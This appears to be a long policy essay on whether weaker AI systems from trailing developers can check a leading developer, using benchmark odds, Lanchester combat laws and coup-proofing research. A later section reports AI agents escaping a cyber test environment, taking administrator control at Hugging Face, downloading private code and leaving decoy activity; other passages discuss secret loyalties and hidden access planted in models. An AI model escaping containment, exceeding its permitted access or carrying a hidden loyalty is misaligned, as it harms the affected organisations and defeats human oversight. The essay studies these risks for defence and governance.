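| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, all subjects | 460 | 14 | 93% | 61% | 12% |

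With a 460-point lead, the leader succeeds nearly twice as often as the follower on tasks the follower solves half the time, and about 12 times as often on tasks the follower solves one time in a hundred.

The uncertainty in the scores matters little here. CAISI gives a margin of error of ±28 points for both V4 Pro's and GPT-5.5's scores. If the two errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, and the 93% in the table could be from 92% to 95%.

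CAISI's figures also give a rough conversion from months of lead to odds of solving a task. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which came out about eight months before GPT-5.5, so the frontier rose by about 460 points in that time. At that pace, a one-month lead makes the leader's odds 1.4 times the follower's, a three-month lead 2.7 times and a six-month lead about 7 times. If the follower solves a task half the time, a leader three months ahead solves it 73% of the time, and one six months ahead 88% of the time. The conversion holds only for CAISI's mixture of subjects and for that period.

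### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability compound when every step of a task must succeed, as in AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network. Suppose a follower gets each step right 90% of the time and the leader 98%. Their odds of success on each step are 9 to 1 and 49 to 1, a gap of about 290 points, which is close to the gap on CAISI's private software test. The follower completes a five-step task 59% of the time and a 32-step task 3% of the time, compared with 90% and 52% for the leader. The leader can complete a 34-step task about half the time, but the follower achieves that rate only on tasks of six or seven steps.

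The calculation assumes that one mistake makes the whole task fail. If each side notices its failed steps and can retry each one once, with the same chance of success, the follower's reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%. It then completes all 32 steps 72% of the time, compared with 99% for the leader. A follower is therefore at the greatest disadvantage on long tasks where mistakes are irreversible or go unnoticed.

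Chess games between language models show how an advantage builds up during play. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models play chess, poker and the deception game Werewolf against each other on Kaggle, a competition platform that Google owns. A chess program estimated each side's chance of winning throughout every chess game. The models were roughly level in the opening, but the weaker ones steadily lost ground in the middle game. Weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as a game went on.

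*GENSTRAT* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared the six best models with the three weakest on a set of 50 strategy games. The best models' lead was about 1.9 chips per game larger in the games where the best move depended most on how play unfolded than in those where it depended least. However, their lead was smaller in games that rewarded understanding the opponent well.

### Repeated attempts

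A follower with a cheap model can make up for a low success rate by trying more often. On short cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, so V4 Pro could make almost 45 attempts for the price of one. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The savings were much smaller with GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models, which could make fewer than two runs for the price of one by Opus 4.5.

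If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 45 attempts give 99%. At 1% per attempt, 45 attempts give only 36%, and if the chance is zero, more attempts don't help.

The same formula gives the number of attempts a follower needs to match a single attempt by a leader who is 460 points ahead. A follower that succeeds half the time needs four attempts, and one that succeeds 10% of the time needs nine. On harder tasks the number rises towards a limit of 14, the factor by which the lead multiplies the odds of success. At V4 Pro's prices, 14 attempts would be affordable for most purposes, but the leader can also try more than once.

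Attempts by one model are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake on a given problem. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the model has a 10% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. In the second case, making ten attempts at each task solves no more tasks than making one.

Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that models solved some problems in 1% of samples or fewer. It treated picking out those correct answers as a separate problem from producing them. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof perfectly, but its check of a program is only as good as the tests it runs.

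Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of imperfect checks. They had models of varying ability write many solutions to short programming problems, kept the solutions that passed the ordinary tests, and ran those through much more thorough tests. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some of these models were so unreliable that even with unlimited attempts they could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

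Suppose a follower is right 10% of the time and uses a check that passes every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, ten correct and nine wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is correct only 53% of the time. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct. A leader 460 points ahead is right 61% of the time on its first attempt, without any check.

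When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each wrong answer that got through, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. If a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good, it could be best not to use the weak model at all. They tested models from 2024 on short exercises, but the argument does not depend on either.

Finally, a failed attempt may end the contest. Suppose an intruder succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the defenders notice one in five failed attempts and permanently shut out any intruder they notice. The intruder's chance of ever succeeding is then 36%, even with unlimited attempts. If the defenders notice every failure, the chance falls to 10%. A leader that succeeds in 61% of attempts would eventually get in 89% of the time against the first set of defenders and 61% of the time against the second. Someone searching their own software for flaws doesn't risk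 being shut out, and can repeat the search as often as they can afford to.

### Numbers against quality

Military theorists have long asked how many poor soldiers it takes to match a good one. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two answers. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives both from simple assumptions about how fast each side destroys the other.

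Suppose R red units fight G green units with aimed fire, and that every unit can always find a target. Each red unit destroys r green units per hour and each green unit destroys g red ones. The losses are then:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, red can never run out of units, so red wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

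The linear law applies to hand-to-hand fighting, in which extra soldiers have to wait their turn, and to artillery firing blindly into an area. Under this law, a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers. To win, a force outnumbered two to one must be more than twice as effective under the linear law and more than four times as effective under the square law.

The winner can depend on which law applies. Suppose a leader has 100 drones and a follower has 200, but each of the leader's drones is three times as effective. Under the square law, the follower's strength is 200², or 40,000, and the leader's is 3 × 100², or 30,000. The follower wins with 100 drones left. Under the linear law, the follower's strength is 200 and the leader's is 300, so the leader wins with 33 drones left.

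Even under the square law, the follower loses if it cannot use its whole force at once. If the leader fights the 200 drones as two groups of 100, one after the other, it destroys both and has 58 of its own left. This matters for the plan to spread military systems over several developers, because two followers that could defeat the leader together may lose to it separately. If they do fight together, MacKay shows that their strength is their average effectiveness multiplied by the square of their total number. So 100 drones of effectiveness one and 100 of effectiveness two could hold off 100 drones of effectiveness six.

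MacKay also describes a case that may suit a technological leader better, in which a few very effective units face many weak ones. The effective units always have a target within reach, while most of the weak units have nothing to shoot at. Numbers then matter much less than the square law predicts, at least early in the battle, and the smaller force can win that stage if it would win under the linear law.

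Neither law predicts real battles well. The best evidence for the square law comes from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an analysis in which the square law explained more than 99% of the variation in the data from that battle. But the linear law explained 90% in the same analysis, so the battle is weak evidence for one law over the other. Studies of the tank battle of Kursk found neither basic law adequate.

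*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, and concluded that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted. MacKay cites *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) for a similarly poor fit. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on data the institute had compiled, eight of them by researchers working without its knowledge. None established the square law, and none really established the linear law.

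MacKay is not surprised, because the square law describes constant slaughter without tactics, and armies in that situation rarely keep good daily records. Where good records exist, they usually describe a series of separate small fights. The laws are therefore useful for working out when numbers ought to matter, but not for calculating how many drones a ministry needs.

### Computing power

The number of copies of a model that a developer can run at once is its available computing power divided by what each copy needs. A leader with more chips than its rival can therefore have a better model and also run more copies of it.

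In a search, the advantages of a better model and more copies multiply. Suppose both sides are looking for the same flaw in a weapon's software. The follower's model finds it in 1% of attempts, and the leader's model, 280 points ahead, finds it in about 5%. If the leader can also run three times as many copies, it searches 15 times as effectively and finds the flaw first about 94% of the time. The follower would need five times as many copies as the leader to have an even chance of finding it first. In a battle under the square law, three times the copies and three times the effectiveness would give the leader 27 times the follower's strength.

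A better model may need more computing power per copy, which reduces the advantage of having more chips. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about four times as much per task as Google's slightly weaker Neon. If prices reflect the computing power each model uses, a company with four times as many chips as its rival could run only about as many copies of Fable 5.2 as the rival could run of Neon.

Prices are an unreliable guide to this because they include the seller's profit or loss. AISI calculated its figures for open-weight models from list prices, although it ran those models on other companies' servers. In a crisis, money might not buy more copies, because other customers could be using the chips. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model still needs hardware to run it on.

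A strong model can do worse than a weaker one if its hardware is inadequate. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 ran on a single graphics card that was too small for it. It exceeded the 90-second time limit on nearly every turn, and its match rate, presumably the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, was 2.5%. Every other model tested, including two much smaller versions of R1, scored at least 38%.

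### Thresholds

All these calculations assume that a weaker model does the same things as a stronger one, only less often. But sometimes the weaker model lacks a skill altogether. This may be true of Kimi K3, which failed to achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of the 41 tasks set by UK AISI and CAISI.

That result could mean that K3 lacked a necessary skill, in which case a million copies would have done no better than one. But K3 could also have had a 7% chance of success on every attempt, about the highest rate consistent with 41 failures. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded more than half the time. Evaluators can't tell these cases apart from one attempt at each of many tasks, but they could learn more by giving the model hundreds of attempts at a few of them.

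Contests can have thresholds too. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of language models fought a simulated war in which neither could see everything the other was doing. A model could win by conquest, diplomacy or nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons decided 46 of the 54 completed matches. Partway through, the designers made bases easier to destroy to make conquest more competitive. Nuclear weapons still decided 28 of the 36 matches played under the new rules, and conquest decided four.

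The longest conquest took 16 turns, as long as the shortest nuclear victory. Conquest therefore worked only for players who finished before nuclear victories usually came. Zhipu's open-weight model GLM 5.1 won two of the four conquests, and Kimi K2.7 Code and GPT-5.5 won one each. The 85% share of nuclear victories is no guide to real wars, because a game's designers choose how decisive its weapons are. But it shows that being somewhat better at everything else can matter very little if one capability decides the outcome.

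### Beating an opponent

CAISI's odds apply exactly to one kind of contest. Both models attempt the same task, and if both succeed or both fail, they draw and try new tasks until only one succeeds. A leader 460 points ahead wins this contest 93% of the time, however hard the tasks are. If the follower needs only a single draw to survive, the leader wins only when it succeeds and the follower fails on the first task. On a task that the follower solves half the time, that happens 47% of the time.

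Opponents also adapt, bluff and hide, which fixed test questions do not. Direct matches show how much this can change the ranking. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess tournament, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1325 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had 236, although both came out in November 2025. With that gap, Gemini 3 Pro should take more than 99% of the points. But in poker, over about 180,000 hands each, Opus 4.5 won 17.6 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2, a worse result than DeepSeek V3.2's. GPT-5 mini, a small model that finished last by a wide margin, won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

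Luck explains little of this, because each pair played 20,000 hands and replayed every deal with the cards swapped. Gemini 3 Pro folded far more often than the other models when an opponent raised, which may partly explain the result. A careful style that does no harm on an exam can lead to heavy losses against an opponent who exploits it.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write programs that competed against each other in six games, over 1,680 tournaments. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with a rating of 1389, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder came last with 952. That gap implies that Sonnet 4.5 should win 93% of tournaments between the two, the same rate as for a 460-point lead on CAISI's scale.

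Between closely matched models, the choice of game mattered far more than the overall rating. Sonnet 4.5 was only 29 points ahead of GPT-5 overall, which implies that it should win 54% of the time. But it was 442 points ahead in Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer, and 351 points behind in poker. Those gaps imply that it should win 93% of Core War tournaments but only 12% of poker tournaments. A government could learn almost nothing from the two models' overall scores about which would win a particular contest.

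Core War was less predictable with more players. The winner changed from one round to the next 18% of the time with two players and 48% of the time with six. The overall winner's share of the points was 78% with two players and 29% with six. Some of this difference is unavoidable when more players share the points, but it still suggests that a leader would find it harder to dominate several active rivals than one, unless it can deal with them separately.

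Yang and colleagues also let three of the models read their opponents' code in Core War. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by eight percentage points, while the share won by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the three, fell by more than five. Inspection itself may not explain these changes, since GPT-5 looked at the code in only 13% of rounds and Gemini in 53%. Either way, access to the leader's systems is of little use to a follower whose model cannot turn what it finds into a better strategy.

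Other tournaments support the general pattern, with exceptions. In *Agent Island* (2026), which covers 999 multiplayer games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 was well ahead of the rest, but the second-place model would be expected to beat the third-place model only 52% of the time. In *SocialGrid* (2026), larger models usually won, although smaller ones such as Qwen3-30B beat larger opponents in some pairings.

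Specialised software can beat a much more general model. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, language models negotiated over scarce goods against three purpose-built programs. The language models did significantly worse in 42 of 54 comparisons and significantly better in four. They never beat the two strongest programs. For a trailing developer, a narrow tool built for one contest may be a better investment than a slightly better general model.

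### Bargaining

In a negotiation, a better model may win a larger share without defeating the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 made a $931 profit selling to the smaller GPT-5 mini. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5 mini made $680.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this by having Claude models buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees. In some versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

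The people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals just as fair as the others did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and the stronger model in another, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A ministry that relied on a follower's AI to negotiate, or to judge a supplier's offer, might likewise keep getting worse terms without knowing it. However, these were small trades among colleagues, and a ministry would probably examine a large contract more carefully than the employees examined their deals.

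### Attack against defence

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a follower defending itself against the leader. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked test networks while either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended them. The company that makes alias2-mini employs several of the researchers and has an interest in the result.

As an attacker, alias2-mini was much weaker than Opus 4.6, but it matched Opus 4.6 as a defender on the two networks where the researchers compared them. In attacks on eight networks, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 hidden markers that tracked an intruder's progress, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. In the defence tests, the attacker captured all six markers on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one when there was no defender. When either model protected every machine, the attacker captured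 none in an hour.

Both defenders had administrator rights and could act on the machines directly, while the attacker had to find its way in. On the larger network, the defenders succeeded by blocking connections to every server, which would presumably have stopped the owner's staff from working too. This would still get a perfect score on a test that counts only the attacker's successes.

The gap between the two models made no difference to the defender on simple networks, but it mattered a lot in a harder exercise that imitated a technology company's network. The defender had a 30-minute head start. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but alias2-mini failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as it did with no defender at all. Opus 4.6 reduced that number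 by 45%.

### Better experiments

None of these experiments measured how the chance of winning changes as a lead grows from, say, three months to six and twelve. Evaluators could measure this by pitting one leading model against a series of older ones in the same contest and having each pair swap sides. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) already uses a suitable format, in which two models attack and defend identical services on ten machines for 20 minutes. A more realistic version would penalise a defender for shutting out legitimate users and an attacker for setting off alarms.

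War games could cover decisions that no cyber exercise includes, but they would have to separate a model's skill from its tendency to escalate. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models differed greatly in how far they would escalate. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation raised its action above the level it had chosen. A model that loses such a game may be less capable than its opponent, more cautious or unlucky.

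Measuring win rates reliably also takes many matches. If two models are equally strong, the measured win rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way after 40 matches, and by about ten after 100. Evaluators would have to repeat the matches with different amounts of computing power, since a follower that does about as well as the leader with equal resources may lose badly when the leader can run five times as many copies.

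## What can a weaker force or system still do as a check?

A weaker force can sometimes check a leader without being able to defeat it. It may only need to hold out until help arrives, make coup plotters doubt their own supporters, or make victory not worth the losses. Many rulers have kept guards that could not defeat their armies in a war, and political scientists have studied how those guards affect coups.

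### Counterbalancing and coups

The most detailed evidence comes from Erica De Bruin's work on counterbalancing, which used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources to describe the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Coups fail more often against rulers who counterbalance, and this doesn't seem to be because those rulers have weaker armies. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and coup success, and between military strength and counterbalancing. Those correlations don't show how strong a guard has to be relative to the army it faces.

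De Bruin's close study of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, suggests that members of a presidential guard resist coups because the new rulers might disband a force that could help the old ruler return. A rival AI company would have a similar motive, regardless of how good its models are, because a government that took power with the leading developer's help could close the company or seize its chips.

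However, De Bruin found that creating a new counterweight raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. The increase was statistically significant for new popular militias and intelligence services, but not for presidential guards or militarised police. One of her cases doesn't fit this pattern well, because Ghana's president created a presidential guard and fell to a coup in 1966. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Rulers may create new forces because they already expect a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule this out with her data.

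If new counterweights provoke coups, a government that announced a second supplier of military drones might prompt whoever controls the first supplier to attempt a coup before the new drones entered service. It would be safer to bring in the second supplier early, while the first still makes too few drones to take over. A counterweight also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which led to civil war.

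Other researchers are less convinced that rulers gain much overall. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg writes in a review of De Bruin's book that his own research left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but that a ruler's risk of falling to one stayed constant even in regimes that had taken precautions. De Bruin's results are also limited to traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. This leaves out self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes more power, as President Yoon attempted in South Korea.

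### A small force in the right place

Quinlivan (1999) argues in *Coup-Proofing* that a parallel military can serve as a counterweight without matching the regular army in size or being able to defeat it in a full civil war. He says it has to be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight the disloyal troops who reach the places that matter to the regime.

Quinlivan's figures from the late 1990s show how much the balance between parallel and regular forces varied. Saudi Arabia's National Guard had eight brigades and the regular army had nine. Iraq had six Republican Guard divisions and six smaller special brigades alongside 18 regular divisions. Syria had nine regular divisions and only two parallel ones.

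By Lanchester's square law, and with equal weapons, Syria's two divisions would have had about 5% of the fighting strength of the other nine. But they would have faced all nine only if the whole army joined the coup. They would have outnumbered a single rebel division near the capital two to one and had four times its fighting strength. Saudi Arabia increased this kind of advantage by posting the regular army near the borders and National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital.

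Quality mattered more than size. Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia, grew to perhaps 650,000 members during the war with Iran, but it had little training and few heavy weapons, and it frequently collapsed when Iran attacked. The Republican Guard entered the same war as a single large brigade. Quinlivan writes that parallel units need the same equipment as regular ones so that army officers take them seriously, and that the parallel units must believe they can face the army. The record supports relying on a smaller force with similar weapons, but a trailing AI developer may have many systems that are all worse than the leader's.

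We also can't tell from the record how much parallel forces helped, because these regimes took other measures too. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, and then Hafez al-Asad ruled without interruption for almost three decades, up to the time Quinlivan wrote. But Asad also gave key posts to members of his own religious minority and had several security agencies watch the army and one another. Some regimes also limited the stronger force. The Saudi air force, for example, restricted fuel on training flights, which kept its aircraft from flying far. A state could similarly limit which networks and weapons the leader's AI can reach, and this would help a weak counterweight as much as a better model would.

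Matthews (2025), in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coups between 1950 and 2017 succeeded more often when the plotters captured the incumbent, and that capture was less likely where the regime had already created a presidential guard. A country may therefore need little more from its guard than to keep the lawful leader free for a few hours.

### Doubt and delay

Those hours are valuable because other people are still choosing sides. Singh's *Seizing Power* uses a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. It describes coups as contests over expectations, which implies that the stronger side can lose if its own people stop believing it will win.

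The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 is the clearest example of a weaker side stopping a stronger one. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that it failed although all the high-level officers supported it. In Singh's account, as summarised in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the plotters had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were leaving them. The plotters became so unsure of their troops that they cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment.

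Orbach thinks Singh overstates the importance of broadcasts in coups and understates that of beliefs and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. During Japan's attempted coup of February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh's theory implies they should. But they had failed to kill President Erdoğan, who reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

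Plotters in Ghana in 1967 also controlled the messages going out, but loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested them, so doubt isn't the only thing that stops a coup. In Japan and Turkey, though, somebody with recognised authority could still speak and others could still act on what they heard. In a crisis, a trailing developer's AI might contribute most, without any weapons, by keeping a parliament, the courts and the broadcasters connected and helping them show that their messages are genuine.

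### Making success too costly

A weaker force can also try to deter an attack. France built its nuclear force on this idea. In the 1980s it had a few hundred warheads and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands, but France only needed to threaten more destruction than conquering it was worth. Nobody can be sure the threat worked, because the Soviet Union may never have intended to attack.

A simple condition describes when plotters should hold back:

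chance of retaliation × its cost to them > chance of success × value of success

If the plotters expect to succeed 90% of the time, and retaliation would be twice as bad for them as success would be good, they should hold back when the chance of retaliation is above 45%. A follower therefore needs a way to retaliate that survives the leader's first attack, even if it can't win.

Suppose the follower's systems are at ten separate sites, and the leader can disable each one independently with 80% probability. The chance that at least one site survives is 89%, but it falls to 18% if the leader's chance against each site rises to 98%. That rise multiplies the leader's odds by about 12, slightly less than the frontier gained on CAISI's scale in the eight months before April 2026. If test scores carried over to such attacks and the follower's defences did not improve, a lead of that size could turn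 a good deterrent into a poor one. The sites must also run different software, because a single flaw that disabled all ten would remove the benefit of having more than one.

Deterrence would be harder inside a country than between countries. No legitimate counterweight can threaten to destroy its own cities, so it has to threaten the plotters themselves, for instance with prosecution or the loss of the machines they rely on. People who attempt coups already risk prison or death, and De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing doesn't reduce coup attempts suggests that a lower chance of success often fails to deter them. A threat of retaliation also won't deter an attacker if nobody can tell who attacked.

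### Where AI forces differ from armies

Much of the coup evidence depends on officers' reluctance to start a civil war. Singh puts this first among their concerns in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019). This restraint may not apply to autonomous weapons. Yeltsin's rumors would not have affected machines that carry out any order with the right digital signature, and such machines would keep fighting even if their side seemed to be losing.

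Automation also changes how much of the army a plotter can use. Syria's small guard was useful because a conspiracy would probably involve only some of the army's nine divisions. A developer that had built a secret loyalty into its models could simultaneously call on every machine running them. The counterweight would then face all of the leader's machines, so the leader's share of the force matters as much as its lead in capability.

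Speed may be the greatest difference. The 1991 coup lasted about three days and the Japanese one four, which gave generals, crowds and an emperor time to intervene. A weaker force buys enough time if:

time the leader needs to win unopposed + delay the weaker force causes > time others need to rally

If lawful forces need 48 hours to organise and the leader could take control in six, the weaker force has to delay the leader by another 42 hours. If the leader would need two weeks, the lawful forces have time to organise even without a counterweight. AI could shorten the time the leader needs much more than the time a parliament needs to meet and agree.

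Some of these changes help the defenders. A counterweight made of machines won't stand aside out of fear, provided that its rules require it to act in a constitutional crisis. Plotters with an obedient robot army also still need people for now, including bankers, engineers who run power stations and data centres, and foreign officials who decide whether to recognise the new government, and those people can hesitate. The fewer of them a regime needs, the less a counterweight can achieve by creating doubt.

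### Replacing the leader's systems

Replacing the leader's AI requires the least capability, because the follower's system only has to do the job acceptably, not outperform the leader's. If a ministry's AI handled benefit claims well enough in December 2025, a follower that has since matched the best AI of that date can probably handle them too, however much the leader has improved. As a rough rule for ordinary work, the follower can trail by as long as AI has been doing the job acceptably.

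The rule protects old tasks better than new ones. A ministry that gives each new model harder work will soon depend on things only the newest model can do. For example, a service that relied on Claude Fable 5.2's higher success rate on freelance projects would have had no equal substitute on the day Anthropic presented the model in November 2026.

To substitute for the leader, a trailing developer must have a model that is strong in the relevant subject and enough chips to take on the extra work. A ministry could check both by routinely giving the trailing developer a tenth of its real cases. This would reveal problems that a benchmark misses, and staff would already know how to use the trailing developer's model when they needed it.

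If the leader tries to prevent its replacement, for example by leaving hidden access in the systems it hands over, the ministry needs a follower that can secure those systems as well as run them.

### Defending against the leader

A defender's control of its own network can make up for having a weaker model. In an experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, it did so on the simple networks but not on the more complicated one.

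The defender can also start work long before an attack. Suppose a system has 20 flaws that the leader could exploit, and the defender's model has a 95% chance of finding and repairing each one. The leader needs only one unrepaired flaw, so the defender has to repair all 20, and its chance of doing so is only 36%. A better model, with a 99% chance per flaw, would raise this to 82%. Extra layers of protection help almost as much. If the leader has to break through three independent layers, each with 20 such flaws, a defender with the 95% model has a 74% chance of repairing every flaw in at least one layer.

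This calculation assumes that the defender's model has some chance of finding each flaw. If the leader knows a kind of attack that the follower's model can't recognise, repeating the search won't help. In peacetime, though, a defender can also use the leader's products to look for flaws, as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing did, and then check the repairs with a different developer's model in case the leader has left something out.

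### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it did not intend to release, and had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. The models got out of the test environment and looked for material that would help them with their tasks, guessing that Hugging Face might have it.

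Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An independent review by METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

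Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says a monitoring system discovered the intrusion. The system uses an unnamed language model to sort security warnings. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, the company first tried leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

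Some press accounts gave GLM-5.2 a larger role. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used it to detect the breach, and the headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credited it with containing the attack. Hugging Face credits the model only with the forensic analysis. *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) likewise reports that the security team contained the intrusion before that analysis.

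In July, GLM-5.2 was about five months behind the public frontier in cyber skill and further behind OpenAI's research model, but it could still work out what much stronger models had done. Hugging Face had a detailed log and control of its own machines, and the investigators could take their time without the attacker interfering.

The case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could have stopped the attack. The agents moved through several internal clusters over a weekend before anyone removed them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, also said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A hostile leader would probably do more damage and hide its tracks better,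 although these agents did produce some decoy activity, and people can only study intrusions that somebody noticed.

Hugging Face didn't know whose models had attacked it when it published its account. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, but learned who was responsible only because OpenAI investigated and came forward. A leader that attacked deliberately would have kept quiet, and nobody could have been confident about whom to retaliate against.

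On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious network activity to a cyber test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's slowness was therefore not due to weak AI. Alert staff and clear rules about when to shut a system down may contribute as much to detection as a better model.

The case is also strong evidence that access can matter more than capability. The better models were useless to Hugging Face while they refused the work. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". He has an interest in saying so, because his company hosts such models. But Hugging Face also advises organizations to choose and test a model that runs on their own machines before an emergency, and that advice is sound for any institution that might have to resist a leader. The company adds that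 it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

### Detecting misuse

Whether a trailing developer can expose misuse depends on how much easier the misuse is to verify than to commit. An investigator may not need AI to see that an order to troops lacks a lawful signature. Showing that a software update does something its description omits is harder, but an expert can confirm the problem once a model has flagged the relevant lines. A secret loyalty may be the hardest to find, because it could leave no trace in the records until someone uses it. Weaker AI can sometimes supervise stronger AI usefully, but how well depends on the task and the gap between them.

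Long plots give a weak detector many chances. If a plot takes 32 steps and an auditor's model has a 5% chance of noticing each one, it notices at least one 81% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, that falls to 28%. Long chains of steps therefore help a follower as an auditor, even though they put it at a disadvantage as an attacker. This holds only if the chances of detection at different steps are independent, and a model that misses one step because it doesn't understand the plot may miss all the others for the same reason.

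The auditor also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose 10,000 records include ten from a plot, and the follower's model flags five of these and 1% of the innocent records. It raises about 105 alarms, of which five are real. A team could check them all in a week, but a parliament would not have time to do so during a coup that will be over by evening. A better model would help here mainly by reducing the number of false alarms.

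### Opposing the leader by force

Open opposition needs the most capability because the follower's machines first have to survive a cyber attack, its operators have to realise a coup is happening, and its forces have to reach the right places in time.

On CAISI's scale, a three-month lead multiplied the odds of solving a task by 2.7 and a six-month lead by about seven. If the leader's weapons were better in battle by the same factors, which nobody has shown, the follower would need about 1.6 times as many weapons to offset a three-month lead under the square law and 2.7 times as many under the linear law. To offset a six-month lead, it would need about 2.6 times as many under the square law and seven times as many under the linear law. A state might be able to achieve the lower ratios by limiting how many weapons it buys from the leader, but a ratio of seven to one would require it to buy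 almost 90% of its weapons from the follower.

A force that only has to delay the leader can be smaller, as Quinlivan's guards were, as long as some of it survives and others can still come to its aid.

The table lists estimates of how far ahead the leader can be before each form of check stops working. The figures in months assume the pace of progress in 2026, and most are judgements.

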